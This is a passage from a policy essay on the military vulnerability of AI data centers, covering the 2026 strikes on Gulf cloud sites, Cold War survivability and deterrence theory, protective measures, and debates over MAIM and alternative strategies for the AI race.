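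Separate zones protect well against accidents. If two zones each have a 1 percent chance of being out of service on a given day, and the failures are independent, both will be out on one day in 10,000. In a war the failures are not independent, because one enemy can attack both zones in the same month. AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand.

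Most customers nevertheless resumed their work elsewhere. Company notices reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* show that AWS started advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone was damaged, and that most did so before the second failed. They restored backups or copied data they could still reach. The data permanently lost existed only in the damaged places.

An AI developer with backups in another country would avoid that loss, but it might have more trouble than a bank finding somewhere to resume, because a frontier training run needs a large cluster and a bank's website needs only a small share of another region's servers. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) quotes the head of a company that works with AWS on how scarce computing capacity for AI already is.

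The damaged buildings were commercial cloud sites, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model in them. The strikes show that data centers are exposed to attack, but not whether an attacker could stop frontier training. Frontier training also uses different equipment. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, note that a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, and needs more cooling. Replacing AI equipment could take longer than replacing ordinary servers, but there is no case yet to measure.

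The recovery time is also a poor guide to how fast a country could rebuild after a single raid, because AWS was working in a region still at war. It is better evidence about a sustained campaign, in which the owner has to consider whether a repaired building will be hit again.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Vogt and Kollars think Iran also wanted to punish American companies and their customers in the region, and to threaten more attacks if it did not get its way. A few days of disruption could be enough for those purposes. Iran does not appear to have been trying to delay an AI model.

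About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets. Iran also threatened a planned $30 billion AI data center in the UAE but did not strike it, according to Help Net Security. The UAE has since decided to replace the planned campus with smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). At the end of November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-linked data centers in the Middle East if the United States resumed its strikes. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes his prediction that this could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century".

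### When would such an attack be lawful?

The laws of war protect civilian objects, and a data center is normally one of them. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, armed forces may attack an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Many states that have not joined the protocol accept a similar rule. A data center that runs military software can meet this test, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians, including those who depend on its other services. Balents argues that the risk of becoming a lawful target has made hosting military and commercial work in the same building a liability. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for giving the Gulf sites a military use. Even if that is right, Amazon's work for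 the US military would not make every Amazon building a lawful target. Most governments also hold that economic importance alone does not make an object a lawful target, though the United States has argued for including industries that sustain a war effort. An object's intended future use also counts under the protocol, but this is hard to apply to an unfinished general-purpose model.

A state that attacked in peacetime would also need a legal justification for using force. The United Nations Charter recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Supporters of a wider right argue that a state cannot be expected to wait when its enemy may soon be able to destroy it without warning. Opponents reply that almost any government could then justify a war by forecasting a danger. Israel called its 1981 raid on Osirak self-defense,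 but the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn it. A state that bombed a training cluster would have a weaker argument than Israel had, because everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do, while even a model's developers could not yet predict its abilities.

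## What would a survivable AI program require?

A government that wants its AI program to survive an attack has to prepare the program in advance, because international condemnation afterward does not undo the damage. The UN Security Council condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, but this did not restore the reactor. Cold War strategists worked out in some detail how to prepare nuclear forces to survive an attack.

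### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (RAND, 1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the common belief that nuclear powers automatically deter each other. One commentator had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression foolish even for an enemy with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would probably never leave the ground. Even if they were kept at ten separate bases, in shelters strong enough to withstand the blast just outside a bomb crater, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

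Wohlstetter listed six hurdles a force must overcome to retaliate. Only the first three have a clear counterpart for an AI program.

| Hurdle for a nuclear force | Counterpart for an AI program |
|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime at an affordable cost, without accidents or false alarms | Pay for protection while still competing, without leaking the model |
| Survive the enemy's attack | Keep enough chips, power, staff and copies of the model |
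| Decide to retaliate and communicate the decision | Decide who gets the surviving chips and get them working together |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | None |
| Get past the enemy's air and missile defenses | None |
| Destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation | None |

The last three hurdles concern reaching an enemy, which a training run does not have to do. They would matter only if the owner wanted to use a surviving model in a weapon or a cyberattack. Training poses a different difficulty because it has to continue for months, perhaps under repeated attacks.

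Wohlstetter insisted that a force must clear all six hurdles, and that a sensible enemy would exploit whichever it cleared worst. If each of the five wartime hurdles stopped a fifth of whatever part of the force reached it (an invented figure), only about a third of the force would complete the mission. Spending heavily on one hurdle can also cause failure at another. A country that spent its budget dispersing its bombers would have fewer to send through enemy air defenses. Similarly, an AI program that spends money on tunnels or idle spares has less for working chips, so a very well protected program might lose the race without being attacked.

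### What has to survive

After an attack, an AI program's owner might still be able to train new models, run existing ones, or retaliate. The owner could keep one of these abilities and lose the others.

Training is the hardest part of an AI program to preserve, since a finished model can run on far fewer chips at scattered sites. Ukraine's experience with other wartime software is an encouraging sign that finished models could be kept running. When Russian missiles struck its command infrastructure, Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud services and kept operating with little disruption, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (November 2025).

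A country can retaliate without any surviving AI, because an attack on its training clusters leaves its armed forces intact. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, attributes the nuclear peace of the Cold War to guaranteed retaliation. Mazarr wants the United States to have such a wide range of tools for responding that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike on its AI.

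Surviving compute and surviving weapons discourage an attack in different ways. Suppose an attacker values each month of delay at b, and expects the attack and its consequences to cost c. If the attack would delay the rival by T months, it is worthwhile only when

bT > c

Retaliation raises c, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Backups and spare chips reduce T, which they call deterrence by denial. If c is six times b, the attacker needs more than six months of delay. A rational attacker would then have no reason to strike a program that could recover in five months, even if all its main clusters were exposed.

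Nobody can say how many surviving chips would be enough to deter an attack, as McNamara could for warheads, because the value of a month's delay depends on how close the race is and how decisive the attacker thinks the next model will be.

### Air defense and burial

The most direct protection is to shoot down incoming drones and missiles. Brookings lists air defenses, anti-drone jamming, and reinforced buildings as available measures, but warns that they are costly and may fail against sustained attacks by cheap drones. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that nothing can currently defend an above-ground data center from the most advanced missiles.

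American planners had a similar problem in the 1960s. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Air Force general Glenn Kent recounts a study he led on ways to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, including missile defenses, warning systems and fallout shelters. The study concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defenses with a larger attack, and for less money than the defenses cost. This helped shift American policy toward protecting the ability to retaliate.

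That conclusion may be too pessimistic for data centers. An attacker already committed to general nuclear war could add warheads without making the war much worse for itself. A government planning a limited raid on data centers hopes to avoid a general war, so a defense that forced it to launch a much bigger attack might make the raid pointless. Air defense could therefore be useful even if a determined enemy could defeat it.

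Burying a data center would make it harder to destroy, and Wohlstetter's civil defense estimates suggest how much a deep shelter can help. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. Killing half would take about 60 weapons if the residents had good blast shelters, and might take over a thousand if the shelters were in deep rock.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it impractical to bury a frontier project's data center. They claim that burial can take three to five times as long as a standard build and would push total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They also expect cooling to be a difficult engineering problem at that scale. An owner who later needed ten times as many chips would find it extremely hard to fit them in. A rival could still recruit insiders, hack the system, sabotage the site during construction, or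 threaten something else that the owner valued.

They give no source or calculation for the two figures. The spending figure is also hard to interpret because it covers a project of unstated size and does not separate out the cost of burial. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives $30 billion as the cost of a planned 1-gigawatt cluster. At that price, $300 billion would buy 10 gigawatts of ordinary data centers, so the premium for burial could be huge or small, depending on the project's size.

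The same report mentions data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. These show that underground data centers are possible, but provide little evidence of what it would cost to bury a frontier training cluster. Cost may not be the main obstacle, though. Brookings cites projections that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could exceed a trillion dollars by 2027.

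Time looks like a bigger problem. If a standard data center takes two years to build (an assumption), Hendrycks and colleagues' claim implies that an underground one would take six to ten. Even the fastest underground build would therefore take four extra years. If the record for power capacity at a single AI data center kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about 28-fold in that time, and an underground site planned as the world's largest would be fairly small by comparison when it was finished.

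Burial makes more sense for things that do not have to grow so quickly, such as backups or a modest number of chips for running military models. The Straits Times reports that UAE officials are considering a similar approach, in which the facilities that hold the most sensitive data would go inside mountains and only some of the others underground.

### Dispersal and spares

Developers can now spread a training run over several sites, so an attacker has to strike more of them. Wohlstetter thought some dispersal was essential for bombers, partly because a larger raid is easier to detect and harder to coordinate. But he did not think it could be the main defense, because a new base cost its owner far more than the extra weapon the enemy needed to destroy it. A squadron of heavy bombers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could eliminate it cost perhaps $16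 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one or better.

Data centers look no better by this measure. A $30 billion cluster divided among ten sites would still have $3 billion worth of equipment at each. But the number of targets would probably restrain an attacker more than the price of weapons. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, a program spread over hundreds of sites would be fairly safe from a limited attack, even if an enemy could destroy each site cheaply.

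Frontier training is far more concentrated than that. In a Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars describe a trend toward enormous campuses that concentrate economic and military value in a handful of places. They also report that developers plan to build 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote locations to keep cities out of the crossfire, which would protect civilians but would not help the program survive.

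A program also needs reserve chips to restart after losing its main clusters. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and a training run that needs 10 million chip-days. If it uses all the chips, the run takes 100 days. If it keeps 20,000 in safe storage, the run takes 125 days. An attack that destroyed the other 80,000 halfway through would leave 5 million chip-days of work, which the reserve could finish in 250 days. The owner would have accepted a guaranteed 25-day delay to avoid being left with no chips after an attack that might never come. The stored chips would also become outdated as manufacturers released better ones.

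Chips that do other work are a cheaper reserve because they earn money in peacetime. After an attack, a government could pool them for its leading project. In one model, this nearly eliminates the delay from the attack. The government would need to decide beforehand who could requisition the chips and who would operate them. This corresponds to Wohlstetter's third hurdle, making and communicating a decision. He expected this to be a severe problem for submarines and airborne bombers, because an enemy might jam long-distance signals or destroy communication centers. An AI program would have days or weeks to send its orders, but companies that normally compete would have to carry them out.

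The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends that American military commands hold exercises in which they lose data centers or regional power grids and have to switch to backup computing, reroute power and decide which data matters most.

Replacement chips also need buildings and electricity. The institute estimates that a 100-megawatt AI data center takes about 2,700 tons of copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel. It puts the wait for transformers, which connect a site to the grid, at over two years in one passage and more than four in another. It proposes a national reserve of grid equipment. Even if the wait is closer to two years, such a reserve could save more time than a store of chips, and the equipment would stay useful much longer.

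Russia's recent experience shows why an AI program needs to be able to replace its chips. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, these sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Russia is years behind the leading AI countries, so the strikes barely affected the global race. But a country that has to import its chips may have nothing suitable to run its models on after an attack, even if copies of the code and weights survive.

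### Insiders and intruders

Burial and air defense don't stop a disloyal employee or a hacker, and espionage and covert sabotage are the first steps on Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design meant to protect models from the most capable foreign governments. It would divide a data center into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. It would also use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system does what its specification requires. RAND considers the technology ready and recommends such facilities for national security and emergency response.

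These data centers would run models, not train them. Training would probably be harder to isolate, because researchers keep changing the code, bringing in new data and examining the results. Restrictions that protected the work would also slow it down.

Unnoticed sabotage is a particular problem for a program that relies on backups, because each new backup copies the damage. If developers discovered that someone had tampered with a training run 30 days earlier, they would have to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering and repeat a month's work. Storing old checkpoints costs little, but the developers would have to work out which ones were undamaged.

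Governments may not hear about intrusions. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that most AI companies have no obligation to report security incidents. OpenAI decided not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, with no connection to a foreign government. IAPS argues that better reporting would help governments understand the threat and share intelligence with companies. It also calls for identifying key components that come from China and finding more trusted suppliers, since an adversary could tamper with the parts or cut off the supply.

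### Protection since March 2026

In 2025, New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* found no separate effort to protect AI data centers, which officials mostly treated like other data centers. Iran's strikes the following March led to more concrete changes in the Gulf than in the United States.

The main American proposal is to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a legal category that already covers 16 sectors, including energy and banking. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for making AI data centers the 17th, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It also recommended federal minimum standards for physical and digital security, and more data centers so that losing some would matter less. In August, another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed designating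 the whole AI sector. Its report, ARI (2026), stresses that other industries depend on models from a handful of developers, so a flaw in one model could spread widely.

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give companies access to federal services, tools and resources, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Choosing a lead agency will probably cause some difficulty because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

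Industry groups were still lobbying for the designation in late November. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) warns that it could also expand surveillance, since the groups want AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about American citizens. The designation would only be a first step, because somebody would still have to pay for defenses and spare equipment.

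In June, *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a law on the security of federal data centers would soon lapse, with no sign of a replacement.

Reuters' anonymous sources said the UAE's likely plan to split up its 5-gigawatt campus includes interceptors and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Construction of the first gigawatt is expected to continue as planned, with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion or how it would affect the cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

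Russia made operators responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a late-August decree that lets the government temporarily take over facilities whose operators fail to protect them, including from drones. Some data centers had already begun strengthening the defenses around their outdoor equipment. Ukraine struck the Yandex sites about six weeks after the decree, probably too soon for it to have made much difference.

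Amazon has promised to replace its damaged equipment in the Gulf, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Amazon or its competitors there can reasonably assure customers that the disruption will not recur.

### The AGI Rideout proposal

Most of these measures are meant to protect buildings or digital systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a broader proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper from April. They consider an all-out race to AGI dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They argue that the United States should prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely whoever is ahead, much as a nuclear power with secure forces can ride out an attack before deciding how to respond.

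The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would be less likely and would disrupt less of its progress. It would also develop ways to counter new military capabilities that rivals gained from AI. The second part matters because a country could keep all its data centers and still lose a war to a rival with better weapons. Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to avoid a strategic disaster and leave future leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

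*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique published on a blog, disputes the paper's description of Rideout as relatively cheap. According to the critique, the proposal's hardening, redundancy, dispersal, protection for key personnel and new government agencies would all take money and engineers away from AI development. The objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on which measures the government chooses. Extra backups cost very little, while a duplicate of a frontier cluster could cost tens of billions of dollars.

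The critique's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country that had protected its program but fallen behind might never catch up. Surviving the transition would then only postpone its defeat. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with some fields advancing long before others, which would leave time to adapt. Resilience is a good strategy in that case. In a very fast transition, a program would have to recover within weeks to stay competitive, and few of the measures above would make that possible.

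### What could current programs survive?

The United States and China could both still retaliate after losing their AI clusters. They could probably also keep running some existing models, since companies already run models at many sites, but an attack could greatly reduce the number of copies running.

Neither country has shown publicly that it could keep training a frontier model through a sustained attack. The largest clusters are in conspicuous buildings above ground, and the options that would protect them best are either slow to build or unproven at that scale. Both countries have many other chips that they could reassign, but a training program would need those chips to work together soon after the attack. The US government may be poorly prepared to organize this, because it has not settled which agency would be responsible for protecting the sector.

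It is also unclear whether a program could afford strong protection and stay competitive. Companies have commercial reasons to keep backups and use several sites, but little reason to leave expensive chips idle or wait years for a tunnel to be built. A government would probably have to pay for the idle chips and the tunnel.

China may be better prepared than public evidence suggests. The Foreign Policy Research Institute claims that China treats computing as national defense infrastructure and guarantees power to military intelligence centers. These measures could help China keep important models running during a war, but they are not evidence that it could continue a frontier training run.

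## Would the threat of strikes on compute prevent war or provoke it?

An AI program that could not survive an attack might still be safe if potential attackers feared retaliation. Unlike a disarming nuclear strike, an attack on AI compute leaves the victim's forces intact, so even a successful strike would not prevent retaliation. Analysts disagree about whether the fear of retaliation would keep governments cautious or open threats against data centers would make war more likely.

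### Would the victim retaliate?

Karl Mueller argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume that the AI race would lead to war only if a government had a motive to attack and decided that attacking was a good idea despite the likely response. Most writing about AI and war concentrates on the motive, so Mueller looks at the decision.

Mueller expects nuclear and conventional forces to deter any large physical attack on American or Chinese AI. A few small raids with low casualties would not cripple the American AI industry, so the attacker would have to do something drastic enough to make a severe response believable. That response doesn't have to be certain to deter the attack. If, on an invented scale, stopping a rival's model had a benefit of 30 and a nuclear war did 10,000 in harm, a 0.3 percent risk of nuclear war would cancel the benefit. But a government that expected the model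 to bring lasting foreign domination might value stopping it at 3,000, and would then accept a risk of up to 30 percent.

If a strike did little damage, nobody would believe a threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but neither side can know in advance how much damage would make the threat believable. Recent wars suggest the threshold is fairly high. Ukraine has struck airfields and data centers inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already at war and answering Russian attacks, and a peacetime raid by one nuclear power on another's homeland would be far more shocking.

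The victim could instead strike the attacker's data centers, as Ukraine did. This threat is credible because it is proportionate, but it may be too mild to deter an attack. Mueller compares the exchange to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess, which a state that was losing the AI race might gladly do. Suppose such a state values its own AI program at 10 and would gain 30 by destroying the leader's. It would come out 20 ahead even if retaliation in kind were certain. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten a loss of more than 30, or more than 60 if the lagging state saw only an even chance of retaliation.

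Governments can make heavier threats more believable by committing to them publicly, so that backing down would be embarrassing. But leaders often dislike giving up their freedom of action, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. An opponent can also learn from a precise red line how far it can safely go.

Another method on Mueller's list is to put likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. But the remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for data centers would make a strike look less risky to the attacker.

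Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would track the attack and few states could carry one out. A saboteur is more likely to stay hidden and so has less reason to fear retaliation, though an attack small enough to hide will probably do less damage.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

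In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how two sides that want peace could end up attacking each other. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Each also knows that the other is afraid, which is a further reason to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

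This fear is most dangerous when attacking first is much better than attacking second. Let F be a government's loss in a war that it starts, S its loss in a war that its rival starts, and p the chance that the rival will attack. Waiting costs pS on average and attacking costs F, so the government does better by attacking if

p > F / S

Suppose a government with exposed missiles would lose 40 if it attacked first, 100 if its rival did, and nothing if neither attacked. It attacks once it puts the chance of a rival attack above 40 percent. At 30 percent it waits, but if it learns that its rival is also frightened, it may raise its estimate, and the rival may notice its preparations and do the same. If both sides' missiles are secure, the government might lose 95 even if it attacked first, so it would have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack. Strategists use the term crisis stability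 for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation.

Exposed data centers alone do not recreate Schelling's problem. A government that destroyed its rival's clusters would not protect its own, because the rival would retaliate with missiles or hackers that survived the strike. If both sides are certain to respond in kind, both lose their clusters whoever goes first, so F and S are about equal. Rivals with exposed clusters are therefore safer than rivals with exposed missiles.

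Who strikes first matters more if the victim might not retaliate. Suppose two equal rivals each value their own cluster at 50 and the destruction of the other's at 30. If q is the chance of retaliation in kind, an attacker can expect to gain 30 − 50q, which is positive whenever q is below 60 percent. A government would therefore be tempted to attack if it expected its rival to hesitate, and would have reason to fear an attack if it thought it looked hesitant itself. Who strikes first would also matter if AI in the clusters ran the victim's air defenses or cyber operations, since destroying the clusters would then weaken its response.

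A lagging state might also attack to stop the leader from gaining a decisive model, even if it did not fear being attacked itself. The leader might expect this and try to destroy the forces that threatened its AI. Mueller lists such an attack by the leader as one way to protect an AI program, and warns that it could start a major war. The dispute over data centers would then become a contest between missile forces, where Schelling's fear applies in its original form.

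The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how a similar fear could lead Washington and Beijing to release AGI systems they knew to be unsafe. Each would be more afraid of the other releasing one first. A threat of sabotage could add to this pressure if developers thought they had little time before an attack.

### Could shared vulnerability keep the peace?

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to defending two areas each against long-range missiles, a limit they later reduced to one. The treaty deliberately left most of both populations exposed. A good missile defense would have made a first strike more tempting, so the other side would have felt less safe and built more missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

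Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with this arrangement and advise states not to fortify their AI projects. If a state began moving its main cluster underground, rivals might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance and attack while they still could. In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja narrowed the advice to a warning against protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article went further, suggesting that states might agree to keep their compute centralized even after technology made this unnecessary, so that every project remained exposed.

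The comparison with Cold War deterrence works only if data centers are like cities. The ABM Treaty left American and Soviet cities exposed, but both countries continued to protect their missiles, because exposed missiles invite attack. If data centers were like cities, each side would hold the other's hostage and attack them only in retaliation. But under MAIM, states would attack a project because it looked dangerous, before its owner had attacked anyone. This makes a data center more like an exposed missile. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts Cold War deterrence, which depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

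Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They say the parallel with nuclear deterrence was meant to explain the idea, and that MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. MAIM also has the more modest goal of delaying dangerous projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. This position is consistent, but it gives up much of the reassurance that the ABM comparison seemed to offer. Iran has also become a worrying precedent since they wrote, because the 2025 bombing did not end the confrontation.

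Leaving AI projects exposed to attack might not reassure rivals. Mueller points out that rivals would have to believe they could do enough damage to keep the projects' owner from misusing its power. A few nuclear warheads can do that much damage, but American AI is spread over many sites and several private companies. Making all of it vulnerable enough would be physically and politically difficult. Mueller adds that nuclear vulnerability has lasted mainly because missile defense is so hard, rather than because the United States wanted to remain vulnerable.

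### Would the threat deter anyone?

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work, and argues that MAIM does not meet them reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja answer each objection, although some of their answers are predictions about how governments will change.

| What deterrence needs | MIRI's objection to MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
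| A red line that the rival must cross to get what it wants | AI research without people may begin too late for a response | Most projections leave months or years, and states could agree on earlier red lines |
| A way to detect violations | Progress is gradual and hard to judge from abroad | States can spy now and arrange inspections later |
| A line that both sides understand | Developers cannot predict which abilities a model will gain | Vague threats can deter, and talks can clarify them |
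| The ability to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably only delay a project | AI relies on large exposed sites, weak security and fragile supply chains |
| The will to carry it out | Open attacks risk escalation and diplomatic damage | Governments will accept sabotage once they understand the danger |
| A cost greater than the prize | A delay is a small cost compared with world dominance | A determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protection |
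| A rival that responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could make leaders accept unusual risks | Nuclear deterrence has worked even when its assumptions were under strain |

Deterrence requires that a state expect to be worse off if it defies the threat than if it gives in, and this condition may be the hardest to meet. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a March 2025 RAND commentary on MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state that gives in loses its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. If sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping a project, the state has a 40 percent chance of keeping it by continuing and no chance if it gives up. To deter the state, the saboteur would have to threaten something more or offer a reward for stopping.

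Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if the rival keeps going. It could push the rival toward less dangerous methods and make it divert resources from research to protection. A rival that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. These effects could slow a race and perhaps make it safer, but they would not end it. MIRI fears that governments that found sabotage too weak would start threatening targets unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of escalation.

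The owner of an AI project can also threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with such a threat, China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat to argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line, since no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it might also protect data centers, so their example also supports Wildeford and Delaney's objection.

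A covert attack might avoid retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not require anyone to identify the saboteur. A developer that expects sabotage may be more cautious whoever carries it out. However, they also want early attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a red line. An anonymous attack does this poorly, because the victim may not know which state is objecting or what it objects to, and may even mistake the attack for an ordinary fault.

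Governments would also need to start treating some AI training as aggression. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage can be self-defense. But two rival governments could both accept this argument, each seeing its own project as defensive and the other's as a bid for dominance.

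Chinese coverage of the CNAS report suggests how such threats may sound to the country they target. The headline of an article on the portal China.com, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), calls the think tank's discussion of military strikes on Chinese data centers extremely reckless. The headline shows that people may take a study of options as a threat, though it does not reveal what China's leaders think.

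Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other's AI work with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM's talks, inspections and gradual escalation would make a race to superintelligence less volatile. But a government that had publicly promised to act would find it harder to wait for better evidence. MAIM could be stabilizing if states adopted the talks and inspections along with the threats. The danger is that they would adopt only the threats, which are easier because a government can make them without its rival's cooperation.

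A threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could block the attack. A developer that believed this would have another reason to hurry, particularly if rivals seemed close to acting.

### Threats that depend on secrecy

Covert sabotage would probably be easier for a government to order than a missile strike, but it is harder to use as a threat. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long explain the difficulty in "Conceal or Reveal?" (2020). To deter an opponent, a government usually has to show what it can do, but some capabilities work well only while the opponent does not know about them. Revealing such a capability may give a government influence in peacetime, but it gives up an advantage in war.

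Green and Long argue that whether to reveal a military capability depends largely on how well the opponent could respond, and on whether the owner has other ways to do the same job. A country can display an armored division because an enemy that has seen it still has to fight it, but an opponent that learns of secret access to its computers may be able to cut that access off.

Suppose a government has secret access that gives it an 80 percent chance of disrupting a rival's training run. If it revealed the method, the rival could fix the weakness and reduce the chance to 10 percent. If it said only that it had a method, a rival that thought this claim had a 50 percent chance of being true would put the chance of disruption at 40 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a government could be very capable of sabotage and still fail to deter its rival.

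A government could demonstrate one method of sabotage and keep others in reserve. This would be more convincing than only claiming to have the ability, but the rival would probably check its systems and might find the other methods too. A reputation for successful sabotage could also make the threat more believable. Many governments already assume that foreign intelligence agencies can break into important computers, so they might take even a vague threat seriously. But developers could respond by improving their security, which would make the threat less believable over time.

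Secrecy can also create pressure to act early. Routine changes to software or equipment might remove a government's secret access to a rival's systems even if the rival never noticed it, and the rival would probably search more carefully during a crisis. A government that would have preferred to wait might use its access right away if it expected to lose it. Diplomats would then have less time to settle the dispute before the first attack.

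In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume, James Fearon suggests that mutual hacking could make both sides more reluctant to start a war, because a government that suspects its military systems are compromised cannot be sure that a complicated operation will work. Fearon calls this a mild force for peace and limits it to cases where the two sides have roughly similar abilities. A one-sided advantage in hacking could instead make conventional attacks more effective, at least for a while.

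### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and cooperate on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare its AI industry and the rest of society to keep working through attacks and accidents.

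Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Either could easily break a promise not to attack if the other seemed about to win. The rest of the strategy is meant to make that less tempting, since a government that knows what its rival is doing and has strong AI of its own has less reason to panic.

This depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects a sudden strategic defeat. American officials believe their country is ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a long competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single breakthrough seemed likely to decide the race. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to be that breakthrough. Much of their disagreement with Mazarr is therefore about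 AI rather than deterrence.

The proposals also conflict over protection. Mazarr wants to harden and disperse AI facilities, which MAIM's supporters fear would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mueller agrees that a state cannot protect its facilities as much as possible and also keep them vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. But many protective measures add little to a state's ability to attack, so they should not alarm rivals much. Mueller especially recommends getting better at identifying who is behind a covert attack, because this strengthens deterrence without making other states less safe.

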